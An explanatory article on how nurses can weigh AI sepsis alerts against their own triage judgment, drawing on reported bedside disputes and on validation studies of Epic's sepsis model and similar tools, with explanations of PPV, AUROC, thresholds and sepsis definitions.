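# How nurses should weigh an AI sepsis alert against their own triage assessment

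## What does it mean for a nurse and a sepsis alert to disagree?

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to infection. It leads to an estimated 1.7 million adult hospitalizations a year in the United States, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Because early treatment matters, many hospitals run software that scans electronic records and alerts staff when a patient appears to have sepsis or may soon develop it. The alert often goes to a nurse, who may have already examined the patient or be about to. Sometimes the nurse concludes that the alert, or the treatment attached to it, is wrong. Two American nurses have described such cases to reporters.

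Melissa Beebe is an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. An alert flagged one of her patients, a man with leukemia, as septic. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarizes a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, recounts that Beebe was sure the algorithm had not accounted for the leukemia. As she understood the hospital's rules, she had to follow the sepsis protocol for any flagged patient unless a physician approved an exception, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. So she drew his blood, despite some risk of infection and the added cost to him, and the test was negative.

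UC Davis gave the Journal a different picture of its rules. Steps such as the blood draw were recommended, not required, and a nurse who felt strongly that they made no sense for a patient should use clinical judgment and contact the physician. Nurses faced no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care." Both versions have the nurse calling a physician. In Beebe's she calls to get permission, and in the hospital's she calls with a judgment she is already entitled to make, which is a large difference to someone standing at the bedside with a needle. (Who may override what is a question for later.)

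The fullest account of Adam Hart's case is in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026). Hart, an emergency department nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis flag came up in the hospital's system. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to put her in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Then Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the usual large volume of fluid could overload her body and collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the order, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument stepped in and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume.

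An Associated Press story from the year before, *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025), gives a slightly different account. In it, Hart raised his concern with the supervising nurse, who told him to follow the standard protocol. After the physician intervened, the patient received a slow infusion of fluids. Perrone mentions neither dopamine nor an outright refusal. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) carries the same AP account, so it isn't independent confirmation. The patient may have received both the drug and a slow infusion. But the two accounts differ on whether the physician replaced the fluids or only slowed them, and the published record doesn't resolve the difference.

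The hospital's spokesperson told Scientific American that they could not comment on a specific case and that the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) relies only on the Scientific American article for its record of the episode, and does not give an exact date or identify the software's maker.

Both stories come mainly from the nurses in them. Beebe is a representative of the California Nurses Association, whose national union campaigns to protect nurses who disregard automated advice. That is no reason to disbelieve her. But neither hospital has published its own account of what happened at the bedside, and reporters don't write up the alerts that nurses wrongly wanted to ignore. The cases show what a disagreement consists of, but not how often one happens or who is usually right.

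### Disputing the diagnosis and disputing the treatment

Beebe and Hart disagreed about different things. Beebe thought her patient did not have sepsis. Hart objected to giving his patient the fluid, and neither published version of his account has him claiming that she did not have sepsis. She could well have had it, since her blood pressure was very low and a dialysis catheter is a common way for bacteria to reach the bloodstream.

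An alert that was always right would have settled Beebe's dispute but not Hart's. Beebe objected only that the alert was wrong about the patient, whereas Hart could have accepted the diagnosis and still refused to give the standard dose.

That dose is large. SCCM's international guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), suggests at least 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours for patients whose sepsis has reduced blood flow to their organs. For a woman of 60 kilograms, that comes to 1.8 liters. Failing kidneys can't clear excess fluid as healthy ones can, so it stays in the circulation and may leak into the lungs. SCCM rates the evidence for the figure as low in certainty and tells clinicians to consider the individual patient when they choose the starting volume. *Personalized fluid resuscitation may reduce mortality in septic shock*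 emphasizes that weakness in arguing for more research on individualized doses. Hart's objection was therefore compatible with the guideline, but the order he received left no room for it.

We can't be sure the full dose would have hurt her. *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation* lists the dangers for septic patients with kidney or heart failure, including fluid in the lungs, longer time on a ventilator and emergency dialysis. But it also reports that many observational studies and trials found no significant difference in complications or deaths after the 30 mL/kg dose between patients with these conditions and patients without them. It attributes this to sepsis widening the blood vessels, which makes room for extra fluid even in these patients. It also notes that clinicians often withhold the full dose from this group, so the patients who received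 it in the observational studies may have been the ones who looked able to tolerate it. An average across such patients can't show that the dose was safe for this particular woman, and Hart had a sound reason to stop and get a physician.

Beebe's case needs similar care. Leukemia disturbs the white blood cell count, which sepsis screens commonly use, so it can set off a false alert. But leukemia and its treatment also weaken the defenses against infection, which makes real sepsis more likely. The negative test supports Beebe but doesn't quite prove her right, since SCCM warns that no single test should rule sepsis in or out.

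The distinction also changes where the fault lies. Nothing in the published accounts of Hart's case shows that the software malfunctioned, although the AI Incident Database's automated labels put the case under "lack of capability or robustness" in the AI system. The software may have correctly flagged a septic patient, and a charge nurse following a protocol then gave an order that didn't account for the patient's kidneys. If so, a more accurate model would not have prevented the order.

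### What the nurse judges

The definition of sepsis given above, known as Sepsis-3, dates from 2016. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* describes the earlier definition. From 1992, sepsis meant an infection together with a general inflammatory response, which clinicians recognized from signs such as fever and a fast heart rate. That definition was sensitive but had low specificity for predicting organ failure and death, because many people with an infection and a fever are in no great danger. Sepsis-3 therefore requires organ failure caused by the body's response to the infection.

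A nurse who thinks a patient is not septic may mean different things. The nurse may think there is no infection and the heart is racing from pain, dehydration or fear. The nurse may think there is an infection but the organs are coping, or that an organ is failing for an older, unrelated reason, as kidneys do in a patient on long-term dialysis. These possibilities are hard to tell apart in a few minutes, and no quick test can settle whether the nurse or the alert is right. *Sepsis Definitions* quotes Sepsis-3's acknowledgment that no simple criteria, scan or laboratory result "uniquely identify a septic patient."

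In an emergency department, the nurse forms this view at triage, when staff sort arriving patients by how urgently they need care. The triage assessment is the nurse's first judgment of that urgency and of what may be wrong. It draws on the patient's complaint, vital signs and brief history, and on observations that nobody enters into the computer. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that the models lack, for example, information about how patients answer questions and how they walk.

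The software also has advantages, which Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, described in an interview with Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*. It can detect a heart rate rising from 87 to 92 to 107 to 125 over six hours, a trend that one set of vital signs won't show. The kind of triage tool he has in mind can also use the nurse's free-text notes and search old records for things the patient forgot to mention, such as a past cancer or an infected wound. One episode of vomiting, a slightly fast pulse and a borderline fever are each unremarkable, but together they may be a concern in a cancer survivor.

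### How a record becomes an order

Several steps produce a sepsis alert, and they differ between hospitals and products. The best-known American example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into Epic's health record software. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists the inputs to version 2, released in November 2022: age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, medications, procedures, prior use of care and the assessments nurses enter on flowsheets. Version 1 was a regression formula with fixed weights, while version 2 combines many small decision trees, trained on local data to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3.

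The model turns these data into a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* calls such predictions "dynamic" for this reason. The hospital sets a threshold, and a score above it produces an alert. A patient can cross the threshold hours after arrival without any one dramatic event, while a nearly identical patient who scores just below it produces no alert. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but also flags more without it.

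Up to this point the output is a screening result. The hospital's protocol then attaches the sepsis pathway to the alert, usually blood tests, cultures, antibiotics and fluids. SCCM gives separate advice for different parts of this pathway. It favors blood cultures and a lactate measurement (lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen) even if sepsis is only possible. It says antibiotics should start immediately, ideally within an hour, if sepsis is probable or the patient is in shock. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, it suggests a rapid investigation first, then antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection looks unlikely and there is no shock, it suggests holding off on antibiotics and watching the patient closely. A hospital that starts the whole pathway at a single alert threshold ignores these distinctions.

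The alert is not a fully independent second opinion, because the nurse's own charting feeds the score. It can also arrive before the nurse has examined the patient. Hart's flag came up during the ambulance report, before he had seen the catheter that changed his mind.

### Three measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of septic patients whom an alert or a person flags. Specificity is the share of non-septic patients left unflagged. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged patients who are septic. The invented figures below show how much these measures can differ, assuming that 50 of 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis.

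| | Septic | Not septic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fires | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The alert flags 40 of the 50 septic patients, a sensitivity of 80 percent, and correctly does not flag 855 of the other 950, a specificity of 90 percent. But only 40 of the 135 patients it flags are septic, so the PPV is about 30 percent and roughly seven alerts in ten are false. This happens because there are so many non-septic patients that flagging just a tenth of them produces 95 false alerts.

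PPV also depends on how common sepsis is among the patients. If only 20 of the 1,000 had sepsis, the same alert would flag 16 of them along with 98 patients who did not have it, and its PPV would fall to 14 percent. Suppose instead that lowering the threshold in the original group raised sensitivity to 90 percent and cut specificity to 80 percent. The alert would find five more septic patients but also flag 95 more people who were not septic. Real alerts also tend to have a low PPV, as *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found for Epic's version 2.

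A nurse at work sees only the table's top row, the patients who triggered an alert. She sees them one at a time, without knowing whether each one has sepsis. Beebe told Perrone there were so many false alarms that it was hard to tell when an alert was accurate.

### Four combinations

A nurse and a sepsis alert agree when the alert fires and the nurse suspects sepsis, or when neither happens. If neither happens, nobody acts, and a septic patient may go unnoticed for hours. A nurse may also suspect sepsis when no alert has fired. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in National Nurses United's magazine, quotes Beebe: "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off." This kind of disagreement can be dangerous if staff take the missing alert as reassurance, but no protocol pressures the nurse to do something she thinks is wrong.

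From here on, the subject is the remaining combination, in which the alert fires but the nurse who has assessed the patient judges that the patient is not septic. "Disagreement" without qualification means this situation, which is Beebe's. Hart's kind of dispute, over the treatment, can arise whether or not the nurse accepts the diagnosis.

Even Beebe's kind of disagreement is milder than it sounds. A nurse who judges that a patient is not septic seldom means that the chance is zero, and an alert with a PPV of 30 percent is wrong about most of the patients it flags. The invented table implies that any one flagged patient is probably not septic, even before the nurse adds her own observations. Her estimate of the odds may hardly differ from the software's. The remaining question is whether a chance of that size is enough to justify drawing blood, starting antibiotics or giving two liters of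 fluid.

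## How often is a sepsis alert right?

The invented alert in the table was right for 30 percent of the patients it flagged. Real alerts tend to be right less often. When researchers tested the current version of Epic's model at four American health systems, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients went on to meet the criteria for sepsis during their stay. When they checked whether sepsis followed within four hours of each high score, it did 2 to 4 percent of the time. Both ranges are correct, but they measure different things, and a nurse who has heard only one can easily misapply it.

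### Version 1, and what AUROC means

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model (ESM v1) in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, about 7 percent of them with sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model had a sensitivity of 33 percent, a specificity of 83 percent and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12 percent (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, 2026). It missed two thirds of the septic patients while flagging nearly one hospitalization in five. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that even if staff responded only to the first alert on each patient, they would have to evaluate eight people to find one case (University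 of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

The Michigan study also reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.63. Nearly every study of these models leads with this measure, which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen septic patient a higher score than a randomly chosen non-septic one. A coin flip would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. At 0.63, the model puts the pair in the wrong order more than a third of the time.

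AUROC is useful for comparing models, but it's a poor guide to whether a single alert is right. It summarizes performance across every possible threshold, while a hospital uses only one. It also doesn't reflect how rare sepsis is, so a model can have an excellent AUROC even when most of the patients it flags don't have sepsis.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the same model. Singh attributed the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes and dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Under that definition, the model is counted as correct for detecting sepsis that a clinician has already detected. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition he considered imprecise. Patel and colleagues later pooled three studies of version 1 and got an AUROC of 0.65, which is closer to Michigan's result than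 to Epic's.

Those three studies covered hospital inpatients. For the emergency department there is Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, who examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston where the alert was live. Of the patients it flagged, 31.4 percent had sepsis at some point in the visit or the hospital stay that followed. That sounds respectable until one looks at the timing. In half of those cases the alert fired after the sepsis had begun. Only 7.6 percent of flagged patients developed sepsis within the next six hours. (The paper's counts conflict on this point. It gives 550 such patients in one place and 1,126 in another, and the larger count would double the PPV to about 16 percent.)

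*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the four-system study, reports that more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1 as of August 2025, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had moved to version 2.

### Version 2 at four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports the largest test of version 2 (ESM v2) so far. It covers 227,091 adult encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), six Emory hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. All four systems had tuned the model to their own past patients before switching it on. To compare them fairly, the researchers found the score threshold at each site that would flag 60 percent of patients with sepsis,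 then counted how many patients without sepsis it would also flag.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV, whole stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV, next four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

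Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site. At the same 60 percent sensitivity, version 1 had a PPV of only 7 to 14 percent. But version 2 still produced roughly three to seven false alarms for each true one and missed four in ten septic patients.

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than one at OHSU, because sepsis was more than three times as common at OHSU. The MetroHealth alert was more informative than Michigan's. It raised a patient's chance of sepsis about elevenfold, from 1.8 to 20 percent, compared with a threefold rise at Michigan. The same score also can't be interpreted the same way at every hospital. A score of 20 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, and it would not have meant a 20 percent chance of sepsis at either hospital.

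A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but many would remain. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* followed 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts, where version 2 ran without clinicians seeing its scores. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82 percent of septic patients, flagged one encounter in five and had a PPV of 11.4 percent. Higher thresholds raised the PPV, but it never passed 50 percent, even at scores that few patients reached, so at every threshold at least half of the flagged patients did not have sepsis.

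The way all these studies identify sepsis can mislabel patients. The four-system study applied a rule to its 227,091 charts instead of having people review them. It counted a patient as septic if the record showed worsening organ function around the time that a clinician took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. Under this rule, a septic patient whom nobody treated counts as non-septic, which makes a correct alert look false. A patient with no infection can also be counted as septic if the alert itself prompts the culture and the antibiotics, and the false alarm is then recorded as correct.

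The researchers acknowledge that this second error may have inflated their results, though sepsis rates at the four systems didn't change after the switch to version 2. That is only partly reassuring, because version 1 had already been prompting cultures and antibiotics at the same hospitals. The Massachusetts result is better evidence because the alerts there were silent and couldn't have prompted tests or treatment. The PPV there was 20 percent at 60 percent sensitivity, in the middle of the range from the four systems.

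### Counting patients and counting scores

The whole-stay PPV and four-hour PPV in the table's last two rows differ by a factor of six or more at every site. The whole-stay PPV is an encounter-level figure, which counts each visit once. The alert is right if sepsis follows at any time before discharge. The four-hour PPV is a prediction-level figure, which counts every score the software produces separately. A high score is right only if sepsis follows within four hours.

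A patient whose score stays above the threshold for a full day before sepsis sets in will have 96 high scores, at one score every 15 minutes. At the encounter level, this patient counts as one success. At the prediction level, the 16 scores from the last four hours count as successes and the earlier 80 as failures. A patient who scores high for five hours and never develops sepsis counts as one failure at the encounter level and 20 at the prediction level.

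*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint from Tufts Medical Center, measured this gap in one group of patients. It covered 31,951 hospitalizations at three Massachusetts hospitals, where version 2 ran silently and untuned at a threshold of 25, Epic's suggested starting point. Counted by patient, the PPV was 14.5 percent, or about six false alerts for each true one. To count by prediction, the researchers checked every hour whether the highest score from the past two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight. The PPV fell to about 4 percent, or 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

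They argue that the usual patient-level method makes a model look more accurate than it is. For septic patients, they had used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which leaves out any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they had used the highest score of the whole stay, but these patients tend to go home sooner (their median stay was under five hours), so the model has fewer chances to be wrong about them.

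However, the size of the effect depends heavily on how the model is tested. At the four health systems, the AUROC fell much less, from 0.82–0.92 when calculated per encounter to 0.75–0.86 when calculated per prediction over four hours. In German intensive care data, *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) found that a different model had a similar AUROC whether the researchers used peak scores or every hourly score, but a lower AUROC when they tested it at a single fixed time before onset. The Tufts method calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. This removes any gain in accuracy that comes from sepsis being more common early in the stay, and may explain part of the large drop.

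For a nurse seeing the first alert on a newly arrived patient, the encounter-level figure is the better guide, because the four-system study timed it from the first score above the threshold. The prediction-level figure overstates how often she will see a false alert, since a run of 20 high scores may reach her as a single alert. However, the encounter-level figure counts an alert as correct even if sepsis appears days later, and she wants to know whether the patient is septic now or will be within hours. The Houston study comes closest to measuring that, since it counted each flagged visit once and looked six hours ahead. But its 7.6 percent figure is for version 1, and the main results for version 2 include no equivalent. The true figure for a first alert from version 2 probably lies between the two PPV rows of the table.

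Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours so that staff receive fewer of them, but this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. In the Tufts simulation, muting for eight hours after each alert lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later true one. If a nurse dismisses an alert and no more follow, that isn't evidence that the software's assessment has changed, because repeat alerts may be muted.

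### Three definitions of the same patient

Sepsis has several official definitions, and the same software can score well under one and be mediocre under another. The Massachusetts researchers applied three of them to their 198,494 encounters.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and training models | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Federal reporting of hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
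| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

SEP-1 relies on the older inflammatory signs together with organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event requires organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment, which makes it more specific than Sepsis-3. The PPV for Sepsis-3 is for a threshold of 9, but the other two may be for different thresholds, so the last column isn't a strict comparison. Still, version 2 ranked patients best under SEP-1, but a smaller share of the patients it flagged met that definition than met Sepsis-3, mainly because so few patients met the SEP-1 definition.

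Even studies that name the same definition can apply it differently. The four-system study used a two-point rise in the SOFA score, which grades the function of several organs from laboratory results and vital signs. The Tufts preprint also cites Sepsis-3 but used the quick SOFA, a shorter bedside version. There is therefore no point in comparing PPVs between hospitals to the nearest percentage point. A nurse and a hospital's quality office can also disagree about whether an alert was false and both be right by their own definitions.

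### Does the alert come before anyone suspects sepsis?

An alert that fires after a physician has ordered antibiotics may be accurate, but it is of little use. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much of version 1's accuracy came from such late alerts. They calculated its accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, each time excluding more of the later scores. When they included every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87 and the PPV was 16 percent. When they excluded scores from after the onset of sepsis, the figures fell to 0.62 and 8 percent. When they then excluded every score that came after a clinician had first ordered a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, and the PPV to 5 percent. In that last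 analysis, the model flagged only one septic patient in five.

In 85 percent of the hospitalizations with sepsis, one of those orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input, so a physician's decision to treat could raise the score. Kamran and colleagues describe this as looking over clinicians' shoulders. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from records containing less information early in a stay. A simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders lost accuracy too, falling from 0.60 to 0.51, but the drop was smaller than for Epic's model.

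*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the earlier Michigan study, measured how many patients the alert might have helped. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 (7 percent) who had not received timely antibiotics.

Version 2 does much better on this test. When researchers at the four health systems moved the cutoff for predictions back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Correct alerts came before that order by a median of 1.4 hours at Emory and 7.1 hours at Michigan, with the other two systems in between. In Massachusetts, using only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference under Sepsis-3, but using only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. A lactate order is often the earliest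 sign that a clinician is worried (in Kamran's data it came first in nearly half the cases), so some of version 2's accuracy may still come from clinicians' suspicions.

These lead times also depend on treating an order as the moment of recognition, and clinicians may suspect sepsis earlier. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3. Reading a vignette about a sick patient is easier than noticing one in a crowded department, so clinicians would probably decide to treat later in practice. Still, 7.0 hours is as long as many of version 2's warnings ahead of Sepsis-3, which had medians of 1.9 to 10.3 hours across the four systems.

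A triage nurse usually can't order antibiotics. If the nurse suspects sepsis at 2:00 and a physician orders a culture at 3:30, an alert at 2:45 counts in the data as 45 minutes ahead of the clinician. None of these studies measured whether the alert came before the nurse suspected sepsis.

### The first hour

These findings apply least well to triage, because Version 2 relies partly on laboratory results, which usually aren't available yet. In Epic's own testing, scores from the first hour varied widely when there was no complete blood count (the routine test that includes white cells), so the company advises hospitals to disregard those scores. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed this advice and excluded every patient who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count. This removed 9.8 percent of septic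 encounters at Emory, 15.4 percent at OHSU, 20.0 percent at MetroHealth and 30.1 percent at Michigan.

The accuracy figures in the first table therefore don't cover an alert that fires on arrival, before anyone has drawn blood. If version 2 produces one, the developer recommends ignoring the score. The patient may still be septic, since the excluded patients were those who became septic fastest, and the model's score wasn't reliable evidence for or against sepsis in them. It is unknown whether this limitation applied to Hart's very early alert, because nobody has identified the software.

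Alerts are also more common early in a hospital stay. In the Tufts data, 13.6 percent of scores crossed the threshold in the first two hours, compared with 1.7 to 2.9 percent afterwards. Sepsis tended to appear early too, with 72 percent of septic patients meeting the criteria within 12 hours of arrival. The PPV was highest near the start of the stay and then fell. A nurse in the emergency department will therefore see more alerts than a ward nurse whose patients are on their third day, and a larger share of them will probably be right.

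Version 2 ranks patients best in the emergency department. In Massachusetts, its AUROC for predicting sepsis eight hours ahead was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. But it ranked patients less well the more urgent their triage category, and the most urgent patients are those for whom a nurse would most like a reliable second opinion. Among patients whom nurses had triaged as "immediate", 18 percent had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.74. Among "less urgent" patients the AUROC was 0.95, though only 30 of 25,534 had sepsis. Most patients in the top category have abnormal vital signs, whatever the cause, so the model has less information for telling which of them have sepsis.

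Other models are designed to produce alerts sooner. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an older one that used only blood pressure, temperature, age, heart rate and white cell count, and was meant to identify septic patients within an hour of arrival. It caught 76.4 percent of cases and wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of other patients. But it was built to detect severe sepsis and septic shock, which only about 4 in 1,000 patients had in its development data. At that rate, its PPV would be about 6 percent. It also still needed a white cell count from the laboratory, which delayed its results.

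KATE Sepsis and a model that Brann and colleagues described in 2024 use only what is available at triage. Brann's model applies language processing to the triage record. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* points out that models that can read notes may pick up things that ordinary data fields miss, such as a nurse's remark that a patient seems confused. Brann's study was retrospective, meaning that it applied the model to old records, and a model can lose accuracy when it moves to a working department. Epic's results can't be used to judge either model, because Epic's model uses different information at a different moment. A hospital that runs either one needs accuracy figures from its own triage desk.

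### Who gets the false alarms

Older patients get most of the false alarms. At Tufts, version 2 of the model had a specificity of 99.2 percent in patients under 34 and 67.8 percent in those over 69, which means it flagged almost a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. Patients over 69 made up a quarter of the hospitalizations but had about six in ten of the false alarms, by a calculation from the preprint's numbers.

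The PPV does not support giving an alert less attention because the patient is 80. It was 13.7 percent among patients over 69, nearly the same as the 14.5 percent for everyone. Older patients had more false alarms, but they also had more true ones because sepsis was far more common among them (7.0 percent, against 0.7 percent in the youngest group). Neither the Tufts preprint nor the four-system study found large differences in accuracy by sex or race after accounting for the underlying rate of sepsis.

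Accuracy also varies by hospital. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of version 1 across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from the other problems of a very sick patient. Patel and colleagues give AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the nine hospitals. Version 2 shows a similar pattern, with lower AUROCs at Michigan and OHSU, the two systems whose data came only from large referral centers.

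This is consistent with Beebe's complaint about her patient with leukemia but doesn't prove it. The nine-hospital study compared hospitals, and those with many cancer patients differ from others in many ways, so it doesn't show that an alert on a cancer patient is more likely to be false than an alert on a patient without cancer. A group can also have poor specificity and an ordinary PPV, as the older patients did.

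### Software from other makers

Duke University's Sepsis Watch has some of the best reported results. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency sites run by Summa Health, a community health system that had no part in building it. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the PPV averaged over all thresholds, ranged from 0.177 to 0.252. Epic's version 2 scored 0.24 on the same measure in Massachusetts. The two groups of patients were different, so these scores don't show which tool is better, but Sepsis Watch still gave false alarms despite its high AUROC.

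Children are an even harder case. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested a commercial alert at two pediatric emergency departments. The alert interrupted the nurse and prompted the team to discuss the patient briefly. The model predicted sepsis less well than its vendor had reported, which the researchers attributed partly to local differences in workflow and charting. Only about 1 in 300 of the children had sepsis. At that rate, even if an alert had 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, about 94 percent of the children it flagged would not have sepsis.

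### What to ask the hospital

Published figures are a starting point. The PPV of version 2 doubled between Michigan and OHSU, and a nurse somewhere else has no way to know which of the two her own hospital resembles. Many hospitals have never checked, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, whose authors urge them to do so. They also suggest having bedside nurses screen flagged patients to separate the true alerts from the false ones, which makes the nurse's disagreement part of how the system is meant to work. To do that job, she could ask whoever runs the software (usually the sepsis committee or the informatics team) for the following:

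- Which product and version is running, and did the hospital tune it to its own patients?
- Of the adults it flags in our emergency department, at the threshold we use now, how many turn out to have sepsis? How many have it within about six hours? A figure for the whole hospital mixes in patients on wards and in intensive care.
- What share of septic patients does it miss at that threshold?
- Can it fire before a blood count is back? If it can, how often are those early alerts right?
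- How did the hospital decide who was septic, and were the alerts silent or live at the time?
- How often does it fire after a clinician has already ordered cultures or antibiotics?
- What are the figures for patients over 69, and for patients with cancer or kidney failure?
- After someone dismisses an alert, how long does the software stay silent about that patient?

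## How well do nurses recognize sepsis at triage?

Researchers have tested Epic's model on hundreds of thousands of hospital visits, but a search found no study in which triage nurses recorded whether they thought each patient was septic and researchers then counted how often they were right. The closest studies use indirect measures, such as how urgently nurses ranked their patients or what ambulance crews wrote down. They suggest that nurses are good at spotting dangerously ill patients but much less reliable at recording sepsis as the cause.

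### Spotting the sickest patients

The largest study, *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026), examined 361,927 adult visits to the emergency department of the Gemelli hospital in Rome between 2015 and 2024. It used the triage category as the measure of the nurse's judgment and tested how well it predicted death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours, which happened to 1.2 percent of patients. It then calculated five early warning scores for the same patients by adding up points for abnormal vital signs.

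The nurses' categories had an AUROC of 0.872. The best of the scores, ViEWS, reached 0.875, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the other four did significantly worse. At about the same sensitivity, the nurses raised fewer false alarms than ViEWS.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse chose "emergency" | 59.5% | 96.5% | 16.7% |
| ViEWS of 6 or more | 59.7% | 94.0% | 10.6% |
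| Nurse chose "emergency" or "urgency" | 90.2% | 68.7% | 3.3% |
| ViEWS of 2 or more | 89.6% | 64.1% | 2.9% |

In the top category, the difference in specificity meant about 12,500 false alarms for the nurses and 21,500 for ViEWS. The nurses also made serious mistakes, putting about one in ten of the patients who died or entered intensive care within a day (417 of 4,238) in the non-urgent group.

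The study doesn't measure whether nurses can recognize sepsis, because its outcome was deterioration from any cause. A nurse who rushed a septic patient through because she suspected heart failure would count as correct. The study also doesn't show how nurses compare with a model like Epic's, since the early warning scores use no machine learning or laboratory results. The nurses could see the vital signs when they chose a triage category, so the study compares vital signs alone with the judgment of a nurse who has read them.

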